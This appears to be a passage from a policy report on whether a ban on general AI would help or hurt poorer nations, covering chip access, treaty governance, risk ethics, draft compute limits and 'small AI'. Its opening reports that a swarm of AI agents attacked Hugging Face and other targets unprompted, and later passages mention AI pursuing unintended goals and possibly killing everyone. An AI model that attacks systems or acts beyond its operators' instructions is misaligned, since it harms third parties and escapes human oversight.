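The most explicit demand to keep the leaders ahead comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who opposes a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. He argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and he is alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being told to.

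Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the danger, and that companies could gain that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The Irish Times quotes a more explicit passage, in which he wants any global decision on pace to be made "in such a way that protects the lead of the US and its allies".

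Amodei would protect that lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also wants better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

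The lead Amodei wants to protect is over China, and a democratic government in Accra might share his reasons. But poorer nations could be affected, because Chinese companies release many of the models that anyone can download. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States, and says it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. If Amodei's measures stopped that completely, people in poorer countries who depend on free Chinese models would be about twice as far behind the frontier.

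The United States could probably slow down without losing its lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) estimates that the country has nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, but he thinks this makes its research only 1.9 times as fast, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. If so, the American lab could match its rival's research speed with less than a third of its chips and use the rest for safety work or for running AI across the economy. Parrack argues that the lead could even grow if American research spending stayed at twice China's.

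ChinaTalk also argues that the United States could slow down and stay ahead. If American companies held back new models for six more months, for example, their Chinese rivals would go about six months without new American models to learn from.

*Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, objects that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The column draws on a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader and a laggard each choose whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether there is a prize to win.

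In one outcome, which the columnist thinks Amodei fears, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid. A larger advantage for the winner also leaves less room for any agreement. So if a race would permanently shut everyone else out, followers have more reason to want a ban, but the leaders have less reason to accept one. The model does not include countries such as Malawi as players.

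Chinese critics made this argument directly. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that Amodei's proposal was meant to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That is a fair description of one of Amodei's stated aims, although he gives safety reasons for it. The same complaint would make little sense against the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which China would have one of the first two seats on the council and the United States would give up its lead.

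### Who could still catch up

A ban may or may not preserve the ranking of countries more firmly than a race would, depending on whether they are ranked by capability, chips or the right to make decisions.

A ban could help countries that are behind in AI capability catch up. A country whose best AI is three years behind America's and improves at the same speed will stay three years behind without a ban. If a ban froze American AI, that country could catch up in three years, at least up to the legal limit. It would probably take longer, because followers learn from leaders and would have nothing new to copy.

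A race could also give one country a lead that no other could ever close. A country that controlled a superintelligence might use it to sabotage rival projects or to threaten any government that tried to build its own. This could hold other countries back more than the nuclear powers' attempts to stop them from getting a weapon, because it could shut them out of the main source of new inventions. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites Reuters for President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". If he is right, poorer nations have more to fear from a race than from a ban.

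This argument assumes that a superintelligence would obey the country that built it. If MIRI is right that it would kill everyone, no country would end up ahead. The argument also assumes that other countries could not soon build or copy one. If general AI spread as mobile phones did, a race would do very little to keep today's rich countries rich, and a ban would do more.

The best evidence on whether other countries can keep up with the leader would be how far the best downloadable models lag behind the most capable ones. If the lag stays at a few months while AI takes over more of AI research, they can probably keep up. If it starts to grow quickly, the first country to automate that research may soon be too far ahead to catch.

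### Who keeps the chips

The AI race is widening the gap in chips between rich and poor nations every year. The Carnegie Endowment expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centers in 2026, including about $670 billion from America's largest technology companies. Poorer nations can't afford to spend nearly that much.

A ban would slow this growth but leave the existing chips where they are, and their owners could still use them to run permitted models. Parrack estimates that the United States could run nine times as much AI as China, even if the two countries' AI were equally good. The US advantage over Malawi would be many times larger.

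The chips would also give their owners a head start if the ban collapsed. Scher and colleagues accept that a country with a large stock of chips might break out of the ban quickly. If the world had scrapped its chips and the means of making them, rebuilding could take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI safely. Scrapping them would put countries on a more equal footing, but poorer nations would lose useful AI too.

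Chips wear out, so in a ban lasting decades, the rules for buying new ones would matter more than who owns chips today. If production stopped, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, countries would become more equal as old chips failed, but only because the leading countries would have fewer. Scher and colleagues would let production continue under supervision, so poorer member countries would need to be able to buy new chips for the ban to be fair to them.

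Poorer nations have no guarantee of access to advanced chips now. In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted every country into one of three groups for access to these chips, with almost no restrictions on a few close allies. The Trump administration signalled that it would repeal the rule before it took effect, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A ban could improve poorer nations' position if it gave every member the right to buy monitored chips on equal terms, or worsen it if it left sales to the discretion of the United States and China. They would lose little from a freeze if their share of the world's chips would otherwise have stayed close to zero, and more if it would have grown.

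### Who decides

The charge is strongest on who gets to make decisions, but poorer nations would have little say in a race either. Scher and colleagues think control of a superintelligence might fall to between one and ten people at a private company. Anthropic expects the political systems under which developers build the most advanced AI to shape the rules for everyone, and gives this as a reason for democracies to lead. Kumari warns that countries outside the contest could lose influence if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race.

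But informal influence can shift as countries rise and fall, while a treaty can make a country's influence permanent. The UN Security Council still has the same five permanent members as in 1945, and each of them can block an amendment to the UN Charter. India, which now has more people than any of them, has no permanent seat. If the United States and China could each veto new members of a council on superintelligence, they might likewise keep rising countries off it.

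A country without a seat might still prefer the ban, because it would delay the irreversible decision to build superintelligence, and the country's government might have more influence when the question came up again. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and agree that their methods work. They add that world leaders may want to deal with the concentration of power first.

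How much a ban entrenched the leading countries would then depend on who could admit new council members and who judged whether the conditions for ending the ban had been met. It would also depend on whether the treaty expired unless its members renewed it. If it did, countries that were behind could demand better terms at each renewal, as the non-nuclear states could have done in 1995, when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension.

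## The argument that a ban is in the interest of the global poor

Some people think a ban would help poorer nations. They argue that a ban would deprive poor people of little if general AI would probably kill them, and that foreign companies have no right to gamble with their lives. They also expect AI accidents and attacks to do the most damage in countries with weak hospitals, cyber defences and governments.

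### What a ban takes away

A ban on general AI deprives poor people of its benefits only if they could otherwise have had them. If general AI would cause a catastrophe, they could not. Similarly, keeping a passenger off a plane that is about to crash does not deprive him of his holiday. The more likely a catastrophe is, the less people can expect to lose from a ban, and the weaker the complaint that it is unfair.

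Suppose a woman in Malawi has 40 years left to live. General AI would give her another ten through new medicine if it went well, and would kill everyone at once if it went badly. The table shows how many years she would gain and lose on average from a permanent ban. The last column gives the loss if the new medicine has only a 30 percent chance of reaching her.

| Risk of catastrophe | Years a ban saves her | Years a ban costs her | Years it costs her with a 30% chance of access |
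|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 36 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 4 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 3% | 1.2 | 9.7 | 2.9 |

If the risk is 90 percent, a figure that MIRI's leadership considers too low, she has almost nothing to complain about. At 10 percent, the ban still takes away nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of her complaint stands. The ban starts to benefit her at a risk of 20 percent if she is sure to get the medicine, and at 7 percent if she has a 30 percent chance of getting it. At a risk of 10 percent, whether the ban is good for her therefore depends on how likely the medicine was to reach her, while at 3 percent she is worse off with the ban in either case. Bostrom's main break-even risk is far higher because he assumes that success would add many centuries to her life.

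The 3 percent figure comes from a forecasting tournament cited in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction this century. Their estimate also covers futures in which nobody builds general AI, so they may think the risk is higher if someone does build it.

Saeri and colleagues also asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe from AI with dangerous capabilities if governments and companies carry on as they are. But these numbers don't belong in the table, because a catastrophe in this survey could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Even after a disaster that killed a million people, more than 99.9 percent of humanity would be alive and could still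 benefit from general AI.

The table treats the ban as permanent and effective. If the ban ended within the woman's lifetime, after researchers had made general AI safer, she would lose less from it. The ban might also fail. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports an objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a halt by one country would give China an enormous advantage. The institute pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by over $53 billion of investment.

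A Chinese system could be as deadly to the woman in Malawi as an American one, and the medicines it develops could be as useful to her. A ban that somebody is certain to break therefore does little to protect her or to keep those medicines from her. It could leave her worse off if the people who break it are more reckless than the people who obey it.

### Risks that other people choose

A gamble can wrong people who never agreed to it, even if its expected benefits outweigh its risks. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people they may be endangering.

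Häggström finds one precedent, the first nuclear test in 1945. Before the test, physicists on the Manhattan Project checked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely, though their written report called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead without anyone consulting the people of Nyasaland, now Malawi.

The taxi passengers would all save the five minutes, but people in poorer nations have little claim on what AI companies earn, because most of the profits and taxes go elsewhere. Of the 109 most important machine-learning models, Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* counts only two from the global South, both made in Egypt.

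Poorer nations have little say in AI governance either. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* gives reasons why rich countries may prefer to talk among themselves, such as reaching agreement faster, but these reasons don't reduce the danger to everyone else.

Häggström does not ask for every person's consent, which would amount to a complete prohibition. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom he cites, thinks that anything less should not be called informed consent, because people who object can't opt out. There is also no obvious level of risk that is always acceptable. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* calls it implausible to set one without considering the benefits.

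Hansson proposes a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. Everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, but that right can be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also ride in buses and buy food that came by lorry.

By this test, building general AI would be wrong if poor people bore the danger and got little back, however much everyone else gained. The same risk could be acceptable if the medicines and income from AI reached them on fair terms and were worth the danger to them. A government that agrees with Hansson might therefore demand a share of the benefits instead of a ban.

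### Whether payment could make up for the danger

Companies could also pay the people they harm. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses a case in which one group gets all the benefits of air travel and another, living under the flight paths, gets only the risk of falling debris. Each of ten million people on the ground has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury, so about ten of them will probably be severely injured. One of the injured, an Amish farmer named Jeb who never flies, loses an arm.

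Endörfer works within contractualism, a moral theory on which an action is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately, so small benefits to millions can't add up to outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about when to assess Jeb's objection. If they assess it before any plane takes off, it rests on only a tiny risk to him and weighs less than the loss of air travel. If they count the injury that somebody will almost certainly suffer, the objection is much stronger.

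The choice affects what the airline owes Jeb. If an arm were worth $1 million, compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of losing it would be one dollar, so the airline could pay everyone a dollar in advance and owe Jeb nothing more. Endörfer finds that callous and argues that victims should get compensation for the harm they actually suffer.

He is writing about routine activities such as flying, but the same reasoning applies to many harms from AI. If AI-written malware is almost certain to shut down some hospitals, a developer could owe payment to a hospital in Blantyre even though nobody could have predicted which ones it would hit. This supports liability more than a ban, because the developer could go on building if it paid for the damage.

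A promise of compensation can't justify a risk of extinction, because the victims could never be paid. But the comparison with air travel gives less support to a ban, since grounding planes only prevents some travel, whereas a tuberculosis patient might die as a result of a ban on general AI. Her objection to the ban could then be as serious as another person's objection to the risk of extinction.

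Häggström's answer is collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He says nothing like this exists now. An American election would not give Malawians a vote. Close to half the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so a global majority would be hard to win without many of them.

Voters would have to decide how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against allowing that much risk for each new model. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

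### Where the damage would be worst

The fullest account of why poorer nations are exposed is *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The paper defines highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable mental work at least as well as people, which is close to general AI. It counts more than 130 countries as the global South, some of them richer than the poorer nations discussed in this report.

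Besides the loss of poorer countries' advantage in cheap labour, supporters of this argument fear that AI would make wars worse. Africa had around 31 armed conflicts involving states in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons would let small groups carry out large attacks, and armies may be more willing to fight if they lose fewer soldiers. Few of these groups could build such weapons, but foreign powers could supply them, as they have reportedly supplied drones to the factions in Sudan. Advanced AI might also guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

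Abungu and colleagues also expect AI to strengthen dictators. Governments can use it to monitor dissidents cheaply and continuously, and it may be less likely than soldiers to refuse an order to attack a crowd. Many countries in the global South lack data protection laws or fail to enforce them, and their courts and civil society groups are often too weak to resist. People in several of these countries trust AI more than people in rich countries do, which could make them easier to manipulate. Abungu and colleagues add that systems trained mostly on Western material could displace local cultures.

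The last danger they describe is that AI pursuing goals its makers never intended could kill very large numbers of people. They call such deaths in the global South "particularly unjust" when caused by technology that mainly benefits the North.

Governments in the global South can do little at home to prevent any of this. People can get around a national block on an AI service with a virtual private network, and the data centers may be abroad. As far as Abungu and colleagues knew in December 2024, no regulator there had investigated how anyone was using AI in its country. They conclude that these countries should try to influence AI while companies are still developing it. They recommend expert study groups, national policies on advanced AI, and coalitions to pressure AI companies and Western governments, but do not call for a ban.

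A ban would help with only some of these dangers. Armies already use AI to choose targets, and governments already use it for surveillance. Scher and colleagues' draft would keep existing AI applications available, so a ban on its terms would prevent only the extra harm that more capable systems could do.

Podar, Baffour and colleagues, young campaigners from countries including India, Ghana, Nigeria and Kenya, fear that AI companies will move risky activities to wherever the rules are weakest. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, written before the Paris summit of February 2025, they compare this to the 1980s and 1990s, when rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones with weaker environmental laws. That trade led to the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste.

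The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. This supports the complaint that some people create the danger and others bear it. The experts also considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors, but the survey did not compare rich and poor countries.

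Past disasters give some idea of how poorer countries could fare. In 2016 hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank, tried to transfer almost $1 billion and stole $81 million. When Ebola struck West Africa in 2014, Liberia had only about 50 doctors for more than four million people. About four in ten of the region's reported patients died, compared with two of the eleven treated in the United States. The same shortage of doctors could make an engineered virus deadlier in West Africa.

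However, poorer countries are not always more exposed. A 2019 index of pandemic readiness ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then lost a great many people to Covid-19. Many poorer countries had younger populations, who were less likely to die of it.

Poor people increasingly rely on digital services, so an attack on computer networks could harm them too, though it may do less direct harm where most people are offline. Podar and colleagues cite research finding that M-PESA, a Kenyan service for sending money by phone, lifted 194,000 households out of poverty, and they note that it brought new kinds of fraud. Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data center capacity, according to CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery*, so a failure abroad could interrupt African services.

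AI could help defenders as well. A central bank with few security specialists might gain more from a system that finds its weaknesses than a large American bank would. A ban would deny the best such systems to the central bank, but also to attackers.

Weak hospitals and cyber defences matter most in disasters that some people survive. If general AI killed everyone, Malawians would be no worse off than Americans. So the argument that poorer countries are more exposed is strongest for limited disasters, after which the survivors could still enjoy the benefits of AI. The argument that a ban takes little away is strongest for extinction, which would leave nobody to benefit. A campaigner therefore can't treat the chance of a disaster that kills a million people as the chance of extinction too.

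### Who speaks for the poor

African researchers have also raised the danger of catastrophic AI, so the fear is not purely Western. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) discussed what countries in the global South could do about this risk a year before the CIGI paper. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group based in Nairobi, though he also has links to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Such work counts against the objection that most campaigners for a ban live in rich countries and have no business deciding what is good for Malawi.

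It doesn't follow that poor people want a ban. Podar and colleagues ask for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, but for other AI they want safety institutes and a part in writing the rules. South Centre's *AI and the Global South* (2026) predicts that AI will bring developing countries both great benefits and risks, and favours flexible rules that include safeguards and promote innovation. The objection therefore fails against people who worry about general AI on poor people's behalf, but it still applies to those who claim that poor people support a ban, because whether they do depends on what people and governments in poorer countries say they want.

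### People who cannot wait

Someone who expects to die soon may reasonably accept a risk that others would refuse. If the woman in Malawi had only ten years left instead of 40, she would lose much less in a catastrophe. If she were certain to get a treatment that gave her ten more years, she would gain from general AI at any risk of catastrophe below 50 percent. If she had only a 30 percent chance of getting it, the limit would be about 23 percent.

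If the risk is 90 percent, supporters of a ban can reply that even she would lose from the gamble. If it is 10 percent, they can't, because on these numbers she should want general AI even if its medicine probably won't reach her. A healthy young neighbour with 40 years left should want it only if her own chance of getting the medicine is above about 44 percent. So at moderate risk, the answer depends on how much better and how widely available medicine would become, and that depends on health systems as much as on AI.

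Unlike Bostrom's heart patient, the sick woman can't take the gamble for herself alone. Her willingness to gamble is a reason to count her interests in the decision, but it can't replace other people's consent. The same is true of her neighbour's wish to wait, because a ban would make the sick woman wait too.

### Estimates from rich countries

Poorer nations might also distrust the risk estimates, which come largely from experts in rich countries, many of whom work for AI companies or for campaigns against them. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* defends such distrust. Experts have been wrong before, and for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong again may be a large part of the danger.

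Experts can underestimate the risk of general AI as well as exaggerate it, so the chance that they are wrong is no reason to assume the risk is low. Most of the promises about what general AI will do for the poor also come from people in rich countries. A finance minister in Lilongwe who discounts the warnings because they come from rich countries should discount the promises too.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that governments may regulate AI without conclusive evidence of the danger. It relies on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle, which allows precautions against the worst outcomes even when nobody can estimate them well. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for proof. But Sunstein also tells governments to choose the methods that cost least, and for a poor country that calculation includes the treatments its people would go without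 under a ban. The added safety from a ban, compared with a less costly measure such as pacing, would have to be large enough to justify the added loss.

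## Which AI poorer countries could still use under a ban

Most campaign statements don't specify which AI a ban would leave available, but the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does. Under it, a clinic in Malawi could keep using a chatbot that exists today, and a university could train its own small models. Nobody could legally train a much larger successor to either.

### The limits in the draft

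A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion steps. A laptop doing a trillion steps per second would need more than 30,000 years to reach that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could do smaller runs without approval.

Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility, which supports the limits on training. By the draft's calculations, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so secretly breaking the upper limit on a small cluster would be too slow to be practical.

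Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, but renting them for a week costs far less. On the same calculations, a training run at the lower limit takes about 2,800 chip-hours and one at the upper limit about 280,000. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a typical rental price in 2025, the first costs $6,000 to $8,000 and the second $560,000 to $840,000. Salaries, data and failed attempts cost extra. Still, many governments of poorer nations could afford a training run that the draft forbids, so the limit would affect more than a few giant companies.

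### A university and a national language project

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six FLOP per weight for each token (piece of a word) in its training text. The table applies this to invented projects. Most countries would make a model for their own languages by further training one that existed before the agreement, and the draft has a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for this.

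| Project | FLOP | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing model with 8 billion weights, using 1 billion tokens of Chichewa | 5 × 10^19 | Free to go ahead |
| Adapt an existing model with 70 billion weights, using 100 billion tokens of Hindi | 4 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Adapt the same model, using 300 billion tokens of Hindi | 1.3 × 10^23 | Forbidden |
| Train a new model with 8 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens | 5 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
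| Train a new model with 70 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^24 | Forbidden |

Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, has so little digital text that a project using all of it would stay far below the ban's limits. The limits would be much more restrictive for work on languages with plenty of text, such as Hindi or Indonesian.

Getting approval could be hard. The developer would hand over its code and an estimate of the FLOP training would use, and give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to all its training data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present at the training facility, and either country's inspectors could refuse. They would allow only techniques on an approved list. A ministry in Lilongwe would probably find it easiest to rent chips in a foreign data center where the inspectors already worked, though it might not want to send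 its citizens' records there.

The rules could also change during a project. If the head of the technical body saw a security risk, he or she could immediately lower the limits for 30 days. Keeping them lower after that would require the agreement of both the United States and China. The technical body could also make exceptions for medical technology and other uses it considered safe, and allow some of them to exceed 10^24 FLOP.

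A university that already owned more than 16 H100s might have to move them to a larger data center and use them over the internet. Scher and colleagues don't think this is too much of a burden, because companies already rent computing that way, but it would be harder for a university whose internet connection often fails.

The restrictions on research could harm universities in poorer nations more than the limits on chips. The draft encourages research on specific applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. But it restricts research that would greatly reduce the computation needed to train powerful general models, as well as research on training them with chips spread across many places. Countries would have to stop their researchers from publishing or teaching anything the technical body classed as prohibited.

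A laboratory with few chips has more reason than Google to look for training methods that need less computing power, or to pool chips with other universities. Scher and colleagues want to restrict this work because it would let people train dangerous models without a large data center. A modest improvement to a small translation model might still be legal, but officials would decide which research to allow. The interests of researchers in poor countries therefore conflict with the purpose of the ban. Exempting those countries would defeat that purpose, because a method published in Nairobi would work just as well in California.

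### Running models that already exist

The draft restricts training much more than use. Scher and colleagues say data centers could keep running old models, and they give existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use.

People could keep using open-weight models that nobody could legally train again. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit of 10^24, and gpt-oss-120B took slightly more. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues accept the continued use of the open-weight ones because governments can't feasibly take back weights that people have already copied. Developers could adapt R1 to a new language or purpose with up to 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of what its original training took.

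A university could run R1 without a large data center. The model needs about 670 gigabytes of memory, roughly one byte for each of its 671 billion weights. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, so R1 would fit on a cluster small enough to need no monitoring. A university that couldn't spend half a million dollars on the cluster could use one of the smaller versions, some of which run on a laptop.

Access to closed models is less certain. The draft doesn't require American companies to keep offering their models, to offer them in Malawi or to charge prices Malawians can afford. Monitors could also order chips shut down if they couldn't verify what the chips were doing. Countries outside the agreement might still rent AI chips remotely, but Scher and colleagues mention banning that too if necessary.

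Old models would also go out of date. The training data for a 2026 model would not include a tax law passed in 2035. Developers could supply the text of the new law with each question or train the model further within the limit, so the gap would be more a nuisance than a reason to stop using the model.

Whether countries would be allowed to keep running existing models also depends on how early the ban starts. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence very much. They write that if companies trained more dangerous models before a ban began, governments would also have to control how people used those models. AI has advanced a great deal since then. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes Mythos, an Anthropic model that reportedly found and exploited unknown security flaws in every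 major web browser tested. Negotiators might well decide that such a model was too dangerous to leave in general use. A later ban could therefore let poorer nations keep better models, but it could also deny them some of the best ones.

### The World Bank's case for small AI

Poorer nations would lose much less under a ban if modest systems can meet most of their needs. When the World Bank (2026) published its report in August, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. The Bank is writing about all low- and middle-income countries, including Brazil and China as well as the poorer nations discussed here.

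The World Bank uses the term "small AI" for systems that work where electricity, internet connections and good phones are scarce. The model may be small enough to run offline on a phone, or it may do only one narrow job. Nuru, for example, diagnoses crop disease from a leaf, and has done so better than agricultural advisers. The model can also be large and run in a distant data center, as long as people can reach it by voice call or text message. In Ghana, Rori teaches mathematics by text message for about $5 per student. Pupils who used it for an hour a week over eight months gained nearly an extra year of learning.

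The World Bank recommends that countries adopt, adapt and then advance. Adopting means using AI tools without changing them. Adapting means changing them to suit local languages, laws and conditions, which the Bank expects to bring the biggest benefits. For example, one medical tool in Nigeria ordered too many laboratory tests because it had learned from medical practice in richer countries. Advancing means building frontier models and the infrastructure to run them. The Bank considers this unrealistic for most developing countries, since the largest American AI companies expect to spend over $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

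Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that indebted governments have little money for expensive AI industrial policies but could still adopt AI.

The draft agreement would barely restrict adopting existing AI models and would permit most adapting of them. Countries could also still build some models of their own. The World Bank mentions InkubaLM, which the company Lelapa AI trained from scratch in five African languages. It has only 0.4 billion weights, so it could have been trained on a trillion tokens and stayed under the agreement's lower limit of 10^22 FLOP. But the United Arab Emirates' 2023 model Falcon-180B, with 180 billion weights and 3.5 trillion training tokens, used nearly four times the compute allowed by the upper limit. Under the agreement, a poorer country could not later train a model with that much compute.

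The World Bank examined public contracts and found that the AI governments in poorer nations buy for internal work is overwhelmingly predictive, meaning it forecasts or scores things instead of writing text. Kenya's courts, for example, use a predictive system to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to mediators. Such systems need very little computation, and a ban on general AI would hardly affect them.

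Many people have yet to benefit from the AI that already exists. By April 2025, 0.7 percent of internet users in low-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with nearly 25 percent in high-income countries. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack regular electricity. For a school without power, a ban on larger models would make no difference for years. But India has more AI activity on the software platform GitHub than any rich country except the United States, so a ban would affect it much sooner than it would affect Malawi.

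### How much small AI owes to large models

Gill was advising governments on what to buy and build. His advice doesn't show that poorer nations would be just as well off if Americans and Chinese stopped training larger models. The World Bank itself says developers typically make small models by adapting larger ones.

One example is a version of SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from the government-backed programme AI Singapore. Its developers took Gemma 2, a free Google model with 9 billion weights, and trained it further on regional languages. Google had trained that version of Gemma by distillation, which means it learned to imitate a larger model. By the rule of thumb, Gemma's own training took around 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which the draft would allow with approval. But the draft would bar developers from using more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new, larger model for it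 to imitate.

Languages with little digital text have also benefited from larger models. A model can apply much of what it learns from English to Swahili, so better general ability often means better Swahili. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it tested the model on exam questions translated into 26 languages. In 24 of them, including Swahili, GPT-4 did better than the previous model, GPT-3.5, had done in English. But according to the World Bank, two smaller models, SEA-LION and Latin America's Latam-GPT, sometimes beat the largest global models in local languages.

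Prices have also fallen as the most advanced models have improved. The World Bank reports that a million tokens from a model about as good as GPT-3.5 cost around $20 in late 2022 and $0.07 two years later. Suppose a ministry of agriculture uses such a model to answer a hundred questions a year from each of a million farmers, and each exchange takes 1,000 tokens. Its annual bill would have fallen from $2 million to $7,000.

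Better training methods, cheaper computing and competition between companies helped lower prices, though the evidence doesn't show how much of the fall came from building larger models. The draft would restrict research on training methods and more efficient AI chips, so prices would probably fall much more slowly. This would matter little for the ministry's simple advice service, which is already cheap, but a service that needed the best models of 2026 might stay too expensive for poor countries to use widely.

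Small AI depends on frontier models, but it could keep improving after a ban began because developers could still distil existing large models into smaller ones, often using less than 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek made its smaller versions of R1 by training other models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. Poorer nations could go on making such models for years, but the new ones would be increasingly limited by the abilities of the old models they were distilled from.

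Even without a ban, poorer nations can't be sure of getting new models they can adapt. The share of notable new models that developers made openly available fell from 56 percent in 2020 to about 40 percent in 2025, according to the World Bank. The Bank worries that countries relying on open models will be left with outdated ones, especially for detecting fraud and cyberattacks. A ban would reduce this danger in one respect, because criminals would also have to use old models.

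### Three kinds of ban

As written, the draft is much stricter than a ban on superintelligence needs to be. The table compares it with two definitions that would still let countries build more AI.

| Scope of the ban | What nobody could build | What poorer nations could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence only | AI substantially better than people at nearly all mental work | Existing models, better ones up to about human level, and new specialised tools |
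| All general AI | AI at or above human level at nearly all mental work | Existing models, better ones short of human level, and new specialised tools |
| Low compute limit, as in the draft | Almost any new model that takes more than 10^24 FLOP | Existing models with limited adaptation, new small models, and specialised tools, some of them larger by permission |

The first kind of ban might allow a general-purpose digital doctor as good as a human one. The second would probably allow a system that matched doctors in medicine only if it fell well short of people in other areas. Under the third, developers would have to build a digital doctor from existing models or within the limit, unless it got an exception as medical technology.

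In practice the difference may be smaller. Inspectors need something to measure, so even a treaty that banned only superintelligence would probably include a compute limit, although negotiators could set it higher.

The level of the training limit would affect who had to stop. If it were 10^26 FLOP, the largest legal training run would cost between $56 million and $84 million at the rental prices above. Few poorer nations would spend that much on a training run, so the limit would mostly stop rich companies. People in poorer nations could still use any new models that those companies trained under the limit and released. Scher and colleagues chose a limit a hundred times lower, for much the same reason that Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict chip ownership so tightly.

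## Health gains that a ban might delay

How many health gains poorer nations would lose under a ban depends on the kind of AI those gains need. Some come from AI that clinics already use, such as software that reads chest X-rays, which almost any ban would still allow. Others would come from better specialised AI, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins. A ban on general AI would permit these programs, though a low compute limit could hold back the largest. Only gains that need AI able to do nearly all of a scientist's work would clearly be lost, so an estimate of the losses that includes X-ray software is too high.

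### An AI adviser in Kenyan clinics

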